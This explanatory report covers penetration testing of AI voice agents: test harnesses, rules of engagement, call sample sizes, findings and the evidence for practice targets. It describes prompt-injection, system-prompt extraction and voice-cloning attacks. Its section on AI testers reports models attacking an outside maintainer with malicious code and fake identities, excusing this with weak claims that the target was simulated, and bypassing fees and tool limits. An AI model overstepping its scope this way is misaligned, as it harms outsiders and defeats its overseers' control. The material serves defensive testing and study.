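Willie Zhang of the security firm ProCircular built a tool that tests voice agents over ordinary telephone lines, and showed it at the DEF CON 34 hacker convention in August 2026. In *For Prompt Injection, Press 1*, Zhang describes how the open-source tool calls a voice agent, speaks an attack scenario using text-to-speech, captures the reply with speech recognition, and analyses the transcript for signs that the attack worked. He wanted to know whether an agent would read out its system prompt or disclose information about other callers, and how far he could push it before its guardrails responded.

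A harness needs three things before it dials. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on testing the services that automate such attacks, calls them the attack objective, the attack surface and the payload. The objective is the violation the tester wants to cause, such as freezing a stranger's card. The surface is the route in, here the phone line. The payload is what the attacker submits, here a spoken request. Keeping them separate helps with Cardinale's planning problem, because a team can keep the same objective and change the payload, or try that objective through a customer record instead of the phone.

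Once the agent answers, the harness has to hold a conversation. It must judge when the agent has finished speaking, the same end-of-turn problem the agent faces. If it waits too long, the agent may hang up or ask whether anyone is there, and if it speaks too soon, it interrupts the agent by accident. With a cascade, each exchange also involves four speech conversions. The harness turns its text into sound and the agent transcribes it, then the agent turns its reply into sound and the harness transcribes that. An error in any of these conversions can change the result.

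The simplest harness reads from a script. This makes calls easier to compare, but a script can't respond when the agent asks an unexpected question. *Aegis* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents in banking, IT support and logistics, uses a second AI model as the caller. The caller gets a goal and one of five personas, talks to the agent over many turns, and tries again after a judge assesses each transcript. An adaptive caller is closer to a real attacker, but a failed attack is harder to interpret, because the agent may have resisted well or the caller may have argued badly. A tester can use the adaptive caller to find an attack and then a fixed script to measure how often it works.

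Scoring is the weakest part of a harness that has access only to the caller's end of the line, because it has no record of the agent's tool calls. As *GreyZone* points out, an attack may have effects that never appear in the reply. A transcript can also miss how the caller applied pressure. *Voice Agent Prompt Injection Testing* (Sharma, 2026), a guide by the founder of the testing company Hamming, warns that a transcript may look harmless even though the call included long pauses, insistence or background speech. The harness should therefore keep the audio.

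Perhaps the best reason to practise before an engagement is to measure how often the harness is wrong, which a tester can do by comparing its verdicts with the server's log on a target they control. Suppose that a harness makes 100 calls and marks 20 as successful attacks, while the log shows that 12 of those were real and that the harness missed another 4. The true attack success rate was 16 per cent, not 20. The harness found three quarters of the successes, and two in five of its alarms were false. With a client who shares no logs, the tester would then know to replay every alarm by hand and to treat a clean result with caution. The error rates will differ somewhat on another agent, but measuring them on a practice target gives the tester some idea of their size.

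Some calls will be impossible to grade because the line dropped or the recording failed. Meyer and colleagues placed 33 calls in a scenario with spoken prompt injection and could grade 32, all of which were safe. They counted the ungraded call as a miss, so the overall completion rate was 97 per cent. That is sensible when measuring whether an agent does its job, but it would be misleading for a penetration test to list the same call as a successful attack. A tester should therefore report the number of ungraded calls separately.

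A harness can also work without transcripts. Promptfoo, a vendor of testing software, offers tests that send audio to a voice model and evaluate the audio it returns, which suits attacks that depend on tone. A test that bypasses the telephone, however, leaves out the keypad and the sound quality of a real line. *Why reliable voice AI starts with continuous testing*, which Balic and Hijazi wrote for Cisco's Webex, recommends testing with poor connections, strong accents, distressed callers, overlapping speech and peak call volumes. These mostly test reliability, but they show a security tester which failures occur without an attacker.

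Software that dials real numbers needs supervision, since a wrong digit connects it to a stranger. DirectDefense's *Hacking the Human Voice* describes a winning entry in a DEF CON contest for AI callers. The team's platform had no way to monitor outgoing calls live, so they added conferencing software that let an operator listen and step in. Their callers targeted people, not voice agents, but a tester could use the same setup to end a call that reaches the wrong person or is about to cause damage.

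Practice tools can have flaws of their own. OSV's *CVE-2026-54695* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in Pipecat, a popular framework for building voice agents. Pipecat's development server accepted test connections without checking who was connecting. An outsider who supplied a phone call's identifier could make the server hang up that call using its operator's credentials. Version 1.4.0 fixed the problem. The server is an example of Cardinale's confused deputy, a program that misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf, and no language model was involved. Testers should keep such servers off the public internet and give them a telephony account that handles no real customers.

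### What consultants report from real phone lines

The most relevant case comes from *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026), the consulting firm Kroll's account of several of its assessments for unnamed clients. On one client's customer support line, an AI agent checked callers' identities by asking about their past transactions and use of the company's services. Callers who passed could reset their account password.

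The agent needed access to the transactions to ask those questions. Kroll concluded that a successful prompt injection could disclose the transactions and lead to a password reset and the loss of the account. It does not report that its testers took over an account. The client's human staff had used the same procedure for years, and Kroll judged that the agent fitted the client's tolerance for risk.

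Human clerks see the same transactions, and impostors fool them too. But an attacker can ring an agent hundreds of times without raising suspicion, unless the operator monitors for it, and wording that works on one account may work on many others. A safer design would have a separate program check the caller's answer and return only "pass" or "fail". The agent would never have access to the transactions, and the reset function would run only after a pass from that program.

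In Kroll's other cases, which don't involve telephones, the same weakness led to different harm depending on what the application could do. A retailer's refund system read photographs of receipts, and Kroll's testers got a refund approved without the usual manual review by laying text over the image. At an online pharmacy, they got past a prompt injection filter and made the chatbot give inaccurate information about drugs. A health insurance app went beyond the guidance it was meant to provide and could also generate a document containing malicious code that might steal health data. Kroll completed more than 100 assessments of systems with generative AI in 2025 and reports "frequently" finding prompt injection, but gives no percentage.

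"Voice authentication" can also mean recognising customers by the sound of their voice. DirectDefense's *Bypassing Voice Authentication with AI* describes a test of this for a financial services company. The testers recorded an authorised user, cloned the voice with commercially available software, and played the clone to the company's automated phone system. They gained access to account information and stock trading. In *Hacking with AI*, a podcast from the security firm TrustedSec (Walton, Tuter and Jones, 2025), Tuter also discusses using voice cloning and tricking an automated phone system.

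The DirectDefense result is more serious than Kroll's because the testers got in, but it is not evidence about prompt injection, since nothing in the account indicates that the phone system used a language model. The flaw was treating a voice as proof of identity, and a company that replaced its old phone menu with an AI agent would keep that flaw if it kept the voice check. The fix is to require something a recording can't supply, such as confirmation in the customer's banking app. A thorough test of a voice agent has to include both prompt injection and voice impersonation, but TEAPOT's phases, judging by their names, mainly cover the agent rather than the caller's identity.

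### Can readers trust people who sell the tests?

Almost everyone who publishes on this subject has something to sell. Cardinale's employer carries out AI security assessments, and he also leads research at RedCaller, which tests phone-based AI systems. ProCircular (2026) announced Zhang's talk in a press release that also promotes the firm's penetration testing. Kroll's case reports end by promoting its services. Such firms benefit if companies believe voice agents are easy to attack, and they have little reason to publish engagements in which they found nothing.

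The usual reply is that open material can be checked. This is a strong reply for VoiceGoat and Zhang's caller, because anyone with the code can see whether a planted flaw is real, repeat an attack, and check whether the harness scores it correctly. TEAPOT has already benefited slightly from openness, since a single reader's question exposed a gap in its documentation.

Case reports offer much less to check. The reasoning about the password reset in Kroll's article holds regardless of who made it, but readers can't confirm what the testers saw. The same is true of *Red Teaming Voice AI* (Stewart, 2025), an article from the security vendor TrojAI that uses an unnamed bank's voice assistant as its example. Client confidentiality makes some of this unavoidable. Kroll deserves credit for including a case in which the design was within the client's tolerance for risk, since such a case does little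 to sell more testing.

Even complete openness leaves the commercial question partly unanswered. Cardinale built VoiceGoat to be vulnerable, so even many successful attacks on it can't show how many banks have the same flaws, or whether TEAPOT finds more than an experienced tester would find without it. To test whether TEAPOT helps, somebody would have to give two groups of testers the same unfamiliar voice agent, teach the method to only one group, and count the real flaws each group found. Someone other than the method's author should plant the flaws.

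## What should a team settle before testing a client's system?

Before an engagement begins, the testers and the client agree written rules of engagement that set out what the team may test, how, when and within what limits. They do this because a stray call to a client's line could freeze a real customer's card, while one to a practice target wastes a few pence. Riley's bank is the client in the examples below.

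### Permission from the client and its suppliers

A team needs the client's signed authorisation before testing, because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act both penalise access without authority, whatever the motive. The person who signs must have authority over every system being tested. A call-centre manager who runs Riley, for example, may have none over the card database behind it. The document should list the testers, the test dates, the numbers they will call from, and a contact at the bank who can confirm at any hour that the calls are a test.

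The bank can authorise attacks only on what it controls. A call to Riley also passes through a telephone provider, a cloud host and one or more model providers, each with its own terms. Amazon Web Services, for example, lets customers test many of its services without asking first, but restricts simulated denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it fails. If the bank rents Riley from a voice platform, which may run other companies' agents on the same servers, the platform's permission matters too.

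Model providers often restrict attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and their automated checks may not distinguish a tester from an attacker. If a provider suspends the bank's account during a test, Riley stops answering real customers. The bank should ask the provider in writing whether it accepts the planned tests, and give the testers a separate account if it can. Telephone providers also need advance notice, because they watch for the bursts of short automated calls that robocallers make. The testers also have to check the terms of the services their own harness uses.

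### Scope, test accounts and false data

Because Riley can take actions, the scope should list which actions are allowed as well as which systems are covered. The bank might allow testers to freeze and replace cards on test accounts but forbid them to attack its staff network. It also has to decide what happens when Riley passes a call to a human clerk. The harness should hang up at that point unless the bank wants its staff tested too.

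A copy of Riley is safer to attack than the live line, but the copy may have an older model, a missing guardrail or a nearly empty database. A reasonable compromise is to make most calls to the copy, then repeat the important ones on the live line using test accounts. If a tester still reaches a real customer's data, the rules should require them to stop, keep only what they need to prove the flaw, and tell the bank the same day.

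The testers need at least two invented customers, one for the caller to pose as and one to attack. If they run several calls at once, each line needs its own pair, or one call may lock an account that another is using. Software should also restore the accounts after every call, since Riley can't freeze a card that it already froze in an earlier call.

Riley can affect people outside the call by texting the phone number on file or posting a replacement card, so both the number and the address should belong to the test team. Each invented customer should have details that appear nowhere else, such as an unusual street name, so that the team can trace a leak to the record it came from. To test indirect injection, the team also needs permission to plant an instruction in a customer record. The bank must make sure that no other system reads that record, because a model that summarises customer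 notes overnight, for example, could follow the instruction.

### A spending cap and a way to stop

A test call incurs charges for both the harness and the agent, because each uses speech services and models billed by the minute or by the token. The two can also keep talking until something ends the call. The cap should therefore cover the length of a call, the number of calls an hour and the total bill. A prepaid balance limits the total better than a billing alert, because calls continue after an alert until somebody reads it. OWASP's resource exhaustion test tries to drive up usage, so it should have its own small budget.

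Either side should be able to stop the test without the other's help. The testers can shut down the harness, and the bank can block their numbers and revoke their test logins. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. It also tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures. For a voice test, that means triggering the shutdown during a call and checking that the call ends, the queue of further calls empties and nothing redials.

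### Recorded calls and artificial voices

A harness has to record its calls, and the law on recording depends on where the people on the line are. US federal law lets one party to a call record it, but California and several other states require everyone's consent. The bank can consent to the recording of its own agent, but a clerk who picks up a transferred call has not agreed to be recorded, which is another reason to hang up on transfer or tell staff beforehand. The agreement should also cover where the recordings go, since a harness may send them to an outside company for transcription.

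US law also restricts calls that use an artificial voice, and the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that this includes voices generated by AI. The restrictions mainly protect mobile and home phones, but they also cover lines on which the called party pays for the call, arguably including a bank's freephone number. Prior consent lifts the restriction, so the bank should explicitly agree in the rules of engagement to receive calls in artificial voices. That consent covers only the bank's own number, so a misdialled call is still a legal problem. If the team wants to clone a voice, it also needs the speaker's permission.

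### From a testing guide to a test plan

The team can now choose its tests from version 1 of OWASP's AI Testing Guide, published in November 2025, which has 32 tests in four groups. Fourteen cover the application, including prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data and the limits on what an agent may do. Seven cover the model, such as whether someone poisoned its training data. Six cover infrastructure, such as supply-chain tampering and plug-ins that exceed their boundaries. Five cover data, including whether the system collects more than necessary.

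Few engagements need all 32 tests. The bank rents Riley's model and can't inspect the training data, so most of the model tests are questions for the supplier. Other tests, such as those for biased content and explainability, matter to the bank but don't normally belong in a penetration test. For Riley, a team might start with direct and indirect injection, data leaks, agent limits and disclosure of the system prompt, then add the infrastructure tests on plug-ins and misuse of capabilities. Grouping the tests also helps a team spot gaps. For example, a plan made up entirely of phone calls would include almost nothing from the infrastructure group.

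A test's title is still far from an instruction that two testers would carry out in the same way. The guide's third application test, AITG-APP-03, is "Testing for Sensitive Data Leak". For Riley, one line of the plan might be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | AITG-APP-03, sensitive data leak |
| Question | Will Riley disclose a customer's address to an unverified caller? |
| Route | Spoken requests from an agreed test number |
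| Target | An invented customer whose street name appears in no other record |
| Attempts | Three fixed conversations, 59 gradable calls for each |
| Counts as success | Before verification, Riley says the street name or confirms a guess at it |
| Evidence | Audio, transcript, tool calls and their results, model version |
| Stop at once if | Riley reads out a detail that is not in the test data |

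The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, concentrates on systems that plan and act. Its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) recommends testing the model's behaviour in isolation, then whole workflows, then how agents depend on each other. It also recommends checking whether the design limits the "blast radius", the damage that can follow from one compromised part. A blog post, *CSA Playbook Empowers Continuous Red‑Teaming of Agentic AI Systems* (2025), lists twelve categories of threat, including oversight bypass, memory poisoning and source obfuscation.

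These categories suggest questions about Riley that a list of single attacks could leave out. Oversight bypass might mean talking Riley out of passing a suspicious call to a clerk. Memory poisoning matters if Riley keeps notes between calls, because something a fraudster says on Monday could affect how it treats the real customer on Tuesday. The tester checks for source obfuscation by freezing a test card and asking the bank to trace that freeze back to the call. The Alliance also wants testing to be continuous. A two-week engagement can't provide that, but the testers can leave the bank a set of test calls to repeat whenever it changes Riley.

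### The rehearsal

The team should then run the whole plan on a practice target, including the parts that seem too simple to need it. The target should be a voice agent with a planted flaw for each important line of the plan. For the line above, the agent could read out addresses without verifying the caller. If the harness places its calls and reports nothing, the fault is in the harness. The team should then repeat the calls on a hardened build, where the harness should report no flaws. If it reports a flaw on both builds, it can't tell the flawed one from the hardened one.

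A rehearsal also reveals faults unrelated to AI. The accounts may not reset, the recordings may stop after ten minutes, or the harness may count a busy signal as a refusal. The team also learns how long a call actually takes, which it needs for the budget. It can write up one planted flaw as a sample finding to check whether the evidence is complete.

The team should fix its success criteria before it calls the client's system. Suppose Riley tells an unverified caller, "That isn't the address we have." One tester would call this a leak because it eliminates a guess, and another would call it a normal refusal. Either rule is defensible if the team picks it in advance. If the team chooses after hundreds of calls without a clear success, it will be tempted to pick whichever rule produces a finding. If the team finds something unexpected and serious, it can still report it as an observation outside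 the plan, and then test it with new calls.

### How many calls are enough?

The plan's 59 calls give a 95 per cent chance of seeing a 5 per cent attack work at least once. For an attack that works with probability *p* on each independent call, the chance of *n* failures in a row, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, must be no more than 0.05, which gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.05, this is 2.996 / 0.0513, or 58.4, which rounds up to 59.

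The same calculation gives an upper limit on the success rate when an attack never works in testing. If all 59 calls fail, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the attack works less than about 5 per cent of the time, because a higher rate would produce 59 straight failures less than one time in twenty. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3 divided by the number of calls.

The table converts this into minutes and money. It assumes that each call lasts four minutes and costs 20 cents a minute, including both sides' telephone, speech and model charges. That price is an illustration, and a team should replace it with the one from its rehearsal.

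| Rate the test should detect | Calls needed | Call minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 56 | $11 |
| 10% | 29 | 116 | $23 |
| 5% | 59 | 236 | $47 |
| 2% | 149 | 596 | $119 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,196 | $239 |

The address test has three conversations, so it needs 177 calls. These take nearly 12 hours and cost about $142. A plan with twelve attacks would take 708 calls, 47 hours and $566. Paying a tester $150 an hour to listen to all 47 hours of recordings would add about $7,080, so most teams will listen only to the calls that raised an alarm and a sample of the rest.

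A 5 per cent limit still allows for an attack that works on one call in twenty, which would take an attacker 20 calls on average, or 80 minutes on the phone. A bank might accept that risk if the attack only reveals a hint about Riley's instructions. If the attack gets a replacement card sent to a fraudster, the bank should probably pay for the 299 test calls, although these would still only lower the limit to 1 per cent.

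The limit also applies to each attack separately. If twelve attacks each work 5 per cent of the time, and the team tries each one 59 times, it has a 45 per cent chance of missing at least one. It will almost certainly find some of the others, which is enough to show that Riley is vulnerable but not to give the bank a complete list of repairs.

All of this depends on the calls being independent. If Riley blocks a number after three failed verifications, the fourth call tests the block instead of the model. If the supplier replaces the model halfway through, the team has two smaller samples instead of one. Ungraded calls don't count, so five of them would reduce the 59 calls to 54 and raise the limit to 5.4 per cent. A clean run also doesn't rule out that a different wording or voice would succeed.

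### When the tester is itself an AI agent

A harness with an adaptive AI caller is already an AI agent. Some teams may also give an agent a command line and web access so that it can probe the servers behind the phone line. The team then has to make sure that the agent stays within scope. Two reports from October 2026 describe models that went out of scope. The models were themselves being tested, but in the first case they were doing a penetration tester's work.

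Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models' hacking skills on simulated networks, where a model has to find a protected piece of data. In July 2026 it ran one such exercise 122 times with seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

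The model could reach outsiders without breaking out of anything, because AISI had given it internet access to download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had not specifically told the model to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty task description made it look as if no legitimate solution existed, but the model also misbehaved in some correctly described runs. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice until 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through the anonymity network Tor. AISI then shut everything down within about an hour.

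A clearer instruction is the obvious remedy, and AISI's researchers tested something close to it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) introduces the work, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and works from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation with no internet access.

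After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said correctly, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12 per cent), though with so few samples the true rate could be about 3 to 31 per cent. The prohibition clearly helped, and it might have worked better in the system prompt than in a summary. But even at 3 per cent, a team using such an AI tester would soon attack people outside the engagement.

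Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by stating, on poor evidence, that the target was simulated. For example, it inferred from a configuration file for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although human programmers routinely use such assistants. An AI tester's reasoning may therefore contain a plausible excuse for an attack, so a team that supervises the tester by reading its reasoning should also monitor which machines and numbers it contacts.

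A newer model may not solve the problem. In a second experiment, with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of samples. The figure was 32 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did it. But the newer Anthropic models suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because the model usually stated that its tool results were fabricated. All the models ran without their usual filters against hacking, which an ordinary customer can't switch off.

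The problem also occurs outside hacking exercises. The second October report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes Claude models that exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed a token or fee that protected some data. They also used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than its earlier security incidents.

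According to PyTorchKR's summary (2026) on a Korean forum for AI developers, the cases that Anthropic described in detail arose during routine work such as web searches and form-filling. In most of them, Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic thought that clearly stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. But it also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its safeguards.

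The first lesson for a penetration test is to give the AI tester an acceptable way to fail. Riley may be secure against everything in the plan. If the team tells the agent that it must find a successful attack, the agent could end up in the same situation as AISI's models when they saw no legitimate solution. The team should let the agent complete the task by reporting "no flaw found".

The second lesson is to enforce the scope outside the model. An AI caller needs to speak, listen, press keys and hang up. It doesn't need a web browser, and it shouldn't be able to choose a number. A separate program can hold the telephone account's credentials, dial only the bank's test line and ignore requests for any other number. An agent that probes servers should run on an isolated machine whose network rules permit connections only to the hosts in the agreement and to the model's own provider. These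 limits also help if the client's system attacks the AI tester, because any text the tester reads can contain a prompt injection.

The team then has to check that the isolation works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. A tester can catch this sort of mistake in the rehearsal by using the agent's machine to try to open an outside website and dial a number that isn't on the list, both of which should fail.

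A person or an automated monitor also has to watch the test as it runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a human. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports similar changes. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident and resumed most of its work around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring. A small testing firm can't match those resources, but it can have a person on duty whenever an AI tester is running, ready to use the stop button they tried in the rehearsal.

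### What a useful finding records

Suppose Riley disclosed the invented customer's street name in 6 of 59 calls. "Riley is vulnerable to prompt injection" would be a poor finding, because the bank couldn't use it to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is or tell when it has gone.

The finding should start with the trace of at least one successful call, including the audio and the tool calls, so the bank's developers can see where things went wrong. The trace can show whether the cause was an address already in the prompt before verification or a lookup that Riley made because the caller insisted. The bank should keep these traces as carefully as passwords, since they contain a working attack.

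The testers should next report the success rate with its denominator, because readers can't tell how uncertain a percentage is without it. Six successes in 59 calls is 10 per cent, with a plausible range of about 5 to 20 per cent. The testers should also say how many calls they could not grade and whether they chose the wording after seeing earlier results. If they tried 30 wordings and reported only the best, its true rate is probably lower than the one they observed. Testing that wording on a fresh batch of calls would correct for this.

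Since suppliers update their models, the record should also give the exact model version if the supplier reveals it, the date and time of the calls, and the versions of the system prompt, speech software and tools. Some suppliers offer only a general name that always points to their latest model, and the date is then the best substitute for a version number.

Testers should describe the impact as what an attacker gains, in terms the bank can act on. A leaked street name may be minor on its own, but it is more serious at Riley's bank, where a caller who knows the name and address on file can pass verification and then order a replacement card. The testers should say which of those steps they carried out and which they inferred.

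The fix should address the cause. For Riley, that could be the same separate pass-or-fail check that would suit Kroll's client. The bank could add a sentence to the system prompt the same afternoon, which might lower the rate, but the team should label this a stopgap in the finding.

The testers then repeat the original calls on the repaired version, using the same success criterion. If the attack still worked 10 per cent of the time, it would fail on all 59 calls in only about one retest in 500, so a clean run would be strong evidence that the repair had made a difference. The testers can also call the tool directly to check whether it still returns the address. They should finish with some calls from an ordinary customer who gives the right details, to check that Riley doesn't pass the security retest simply by refusing everybody.

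## Does practice on vulnerable targets make better testers?

The case for practice targets depends on three claims that need to be tested separately: practice teaches attack techniques, the skill carries over to real systems, and better-prepared testers find more flaws in engagements.

An instructor can find out whether people learn a technique by testing them on flaws they haven't seen, before and after practice, and comparing them with a group that spent the same hours on something else. To find out whether the skill carries over, the instructor can give both groups a realistic, unfamiliar application some weeks later. The claim that practice improves testers' work on client engagements is the hardest to test, because somebody would have to randomly choose which testers practise, send everyone to clients' systems, and compare the two groups' confirmed findings and false alarms.

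Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, show that testers' findings can be compared on a live system. They had ten professionals and several AI agents test a university network of about 8,000 machines. They did not compare practised testers with unpractised ones, and ten people would be too few to do so. With five in each group, a study could reliably detect only a difference of about two standard deviations or more, so the average practised tester would have to outperform almost everyone in the unpractised group.

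### What people learn from security exercises

Most of the research is on capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, in which players solve security puzzles to recover flags. Votipka, Zhang and Mazurek, in *HackEd*, reviewed 31 popular online hacking exercises and noted that little research had examined how such exercises teach.

*Impact of Capture The Flag (CTF)-style vs. Traditional Exercises* (Cole, 2022) compared two kinds of exercise in an introductory undergraduate class. Traditional exercises gave step-by-step instructions, while CTF exercises left students to find their own way to a flag. Students reported significantly more motivation after the CTF exercises, but their scores on the related exam questions did not differ significantly. Both kinds were hands-on, so the study can't show how much students gain from practice compared with none. An exam also doesn't test whether someone can break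 into an unfamiliar system.

In *Effectiveness of CTF education*, a Dutch team, Meinsma, Barjas and colleagues (2022), looked for improvement during a three-day national competition, which they repeated with computer science students at one university. They found no clear evidence that participants improved over time. They also point out that a solved challenge doesn't show that the player learned anything new, since an experienced player may have known the answer already. Players may also copy, and Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang (2020) list plagiarism among the four issues that teachers need to address when they set CTF games as homework.

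Two studies used deliberately vulnerable code. *SYNAPSE* (Ferrara and Sami, 2026) tested an AI tutor that comes with a flawed web shop. Nineteen volunteers completed a session, and their average confidence in finding and fixing web flaws rose from 3.0 to 4.1 out of 5. The study had no control group, and only three people finished the security tasks, although all three chose the right repairs. In *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (Frazier, 2026), a language model planted flaws in students' own assignments. The 71 students found these examples clearer and more relevant than generic ones. Both results are encouraging for teachers, but higher confidence and clearer examples don't show that participants became more skilled.

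The best evidence that security practice changes behaviour at work comes from phishing training. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes a randomised field experiment in which employees did game-like phishing training during their ordinary work for several weeks. They then detected and avoided phishing better than the control group. Spotting a phishing email is a much narrower skill than penetration testing, and the training closely resembled the real task. The result therefore supports making practice realistic, but it is weak evidence that an hour with a toy chatbot helps someone test a bank's phone line.

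### Exercises that involve AI

*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, analysed a competition in which teams used language models to solve conventional puzzles, such as breaking weak encryption, rather than to attack AI systems. The 2025 edition had 299 participants in 95 teams, divided into a beginners' class of 29 people, a standard track of 265 and an expert track of five.

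On the standard track, 22 of the 75 registered teams submitted valid solutions. The 17 teams that steered a chatbot by hand solved an average of 2.7 of the 16 challenges. The two teams with autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and the three that combined both approaches averaged 7.7. Xi and colleagues warn that the more automated teams may have had more experience or done more engineering work.

More flags may not mean more learning, either. The researchers used a language model to classify 48 conversations between contestants and their chatbots. It labelled 29 "AI-dependent", meaning that the chatbot led the work. These conversations averaged fewer than two exchanges, compared with about ten when the contestant and chatbot reasoned together. Two human reviewers checked 15 of the labels and agreed with 12. Xi and colleagues left testing participants before and after the competition to future work,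 so the study can't show what anyone learned.

The course with exercises closest to the practice targets in this report is at Portland State University. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes how students first build applications on language models and then attack vulnerable ones, including PortSwigger's labs. In one exercise, an assistant turns ordinary questions into database commands and can run any command, so a user can delete a whole table. Students then work with a repaired version, whose tool performs one fixed lookup and accepts only letters and digits as a username.

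In another exercise, an agent can search documents and run commands on a computer. One document contains text formatted like the agent's own next step, and the agent carries it out. The weakness resembles the forged tool result in Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent, except that the forged text is in a document. The attack can do damage because the command tool doesn't check what the agent sends it.

The university taught versions of the course twice in 2024, and the slides, exercises and code are public. Feng and Baker-Robinson don't report student enrollment or test results in their paper, so another university could copy the course but couldn't tell from the paper how well it works.

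None of these studies covers people who test AI systems, and there appears to be no controlled study of whether practice on vulnerable AI applications improves their work. Testers very likely learn something from forging a tool result and then seeing the repair stop it, but it is much less certain that they would recognise the same weakness in a client's system.

### Planted flaws and clients' flaws

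The main objection to practice targets is that they leave out much of what makes an engagement difficult. Their flaws are often isolated, and many have published walkthroughs. Trainees also know that a flaw exists, so they have a reason to keep trying. A tester who has spent two days on Riley without success has to decide whether to continue when nobody knows if there is a flaw to find.

Clients' systems may also have flaws in their business logic, the rules for who may do what and when. One of the targets discussed below, a simulated bank, mishandles negative transfers. Typically in such a flaw, the program checks that a customer has enough money but not that the amount is above zero, so "sending" minus £100 takes £100 from the other person. The input contains no special characters, and a tester has to understand what a transfer is supposed to do to notice the flaw.

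Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, built five web applications with 118 known flaws because they considered DVWA and WebGoat too unlike real software. One of the five, an online marketplace called Mercury, handles orders from payment through delivery to completion, as well as refund disputes and transfers between customers. The researchers tested AI systems on these applications in four ways. The table gives the number of flaws Claude Code found.

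| Approach | Mercury, marketplace (32 flaws) | TeamLedger, project management (21) | GraphQL, data service (45) | ProductWeb, catalogue (13) | BankWeb, bank (7) | Total (118) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple instruction to test the site | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 17 |
| Same, with professional security tools | 4 | 6 | 18 | 5 | 3 | 36 |
| Tools and a detailed testing method | 22 | 15 | 32 | 9 | 5 | 83 |
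| Testing method, with ordinary code confirming each flaw | 18 | 12 | 27 | 7 | 4 | 68 |

The method made far more difference than the tools. For example, the agent logs in as two users, tries to reach one user's data from the other's account, and compares the responses before reporting a flaw. People can practise this on a simple target, which suggests that trainees should spend less time collecting clever attacks and more time learning to test systematically.

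In their abstract, Dahiya and colleagues report coverage of 4–8 per cent without security tools and 10–19 per cent with them, but the figures in their table work out at 14 and 31 per cent. The upper ends of the abstract's ranges match the figures for Mercury and TeamLedger alone. The researchers work for SuperIntel, whose security models they tested. They also planted the flaws and wrote the testing method, so the method may suit those flaws unusually well. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Claude Code, the method found 48 flaws and raised 45 false alarms.

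The benchmark also doesn't show whether human skill carries over, because no people took it and nobody compared testers who had trained on DVWA with testers who hadn't. It does show that an AI system with professional tools can still miss most of the flaws in realistic software. The five targets are ordinary web applications, so a tester of voice agents would need similar targets built around a telephone line.

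### When the tester has read the answers

AI testing tools have an additional problem, because their models may have been trained on the walkthroughs. *AWE* (2026), which presents one such tool, used DVWA to choose between three models. The models scored 70, 60 and 55 per cent on one kind of SQL injection. Solutions to DVWA are public, so these scores could partly reflect memorisation.

Some developers deliberately train models on solutions. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a model that improved by 13.1 percentage points on three CTF benchmarks after training on CTF write-ups. This is legitimate, since human students read write-ups too, but developers then have to test the model on challenges the write-ups didn't cover.

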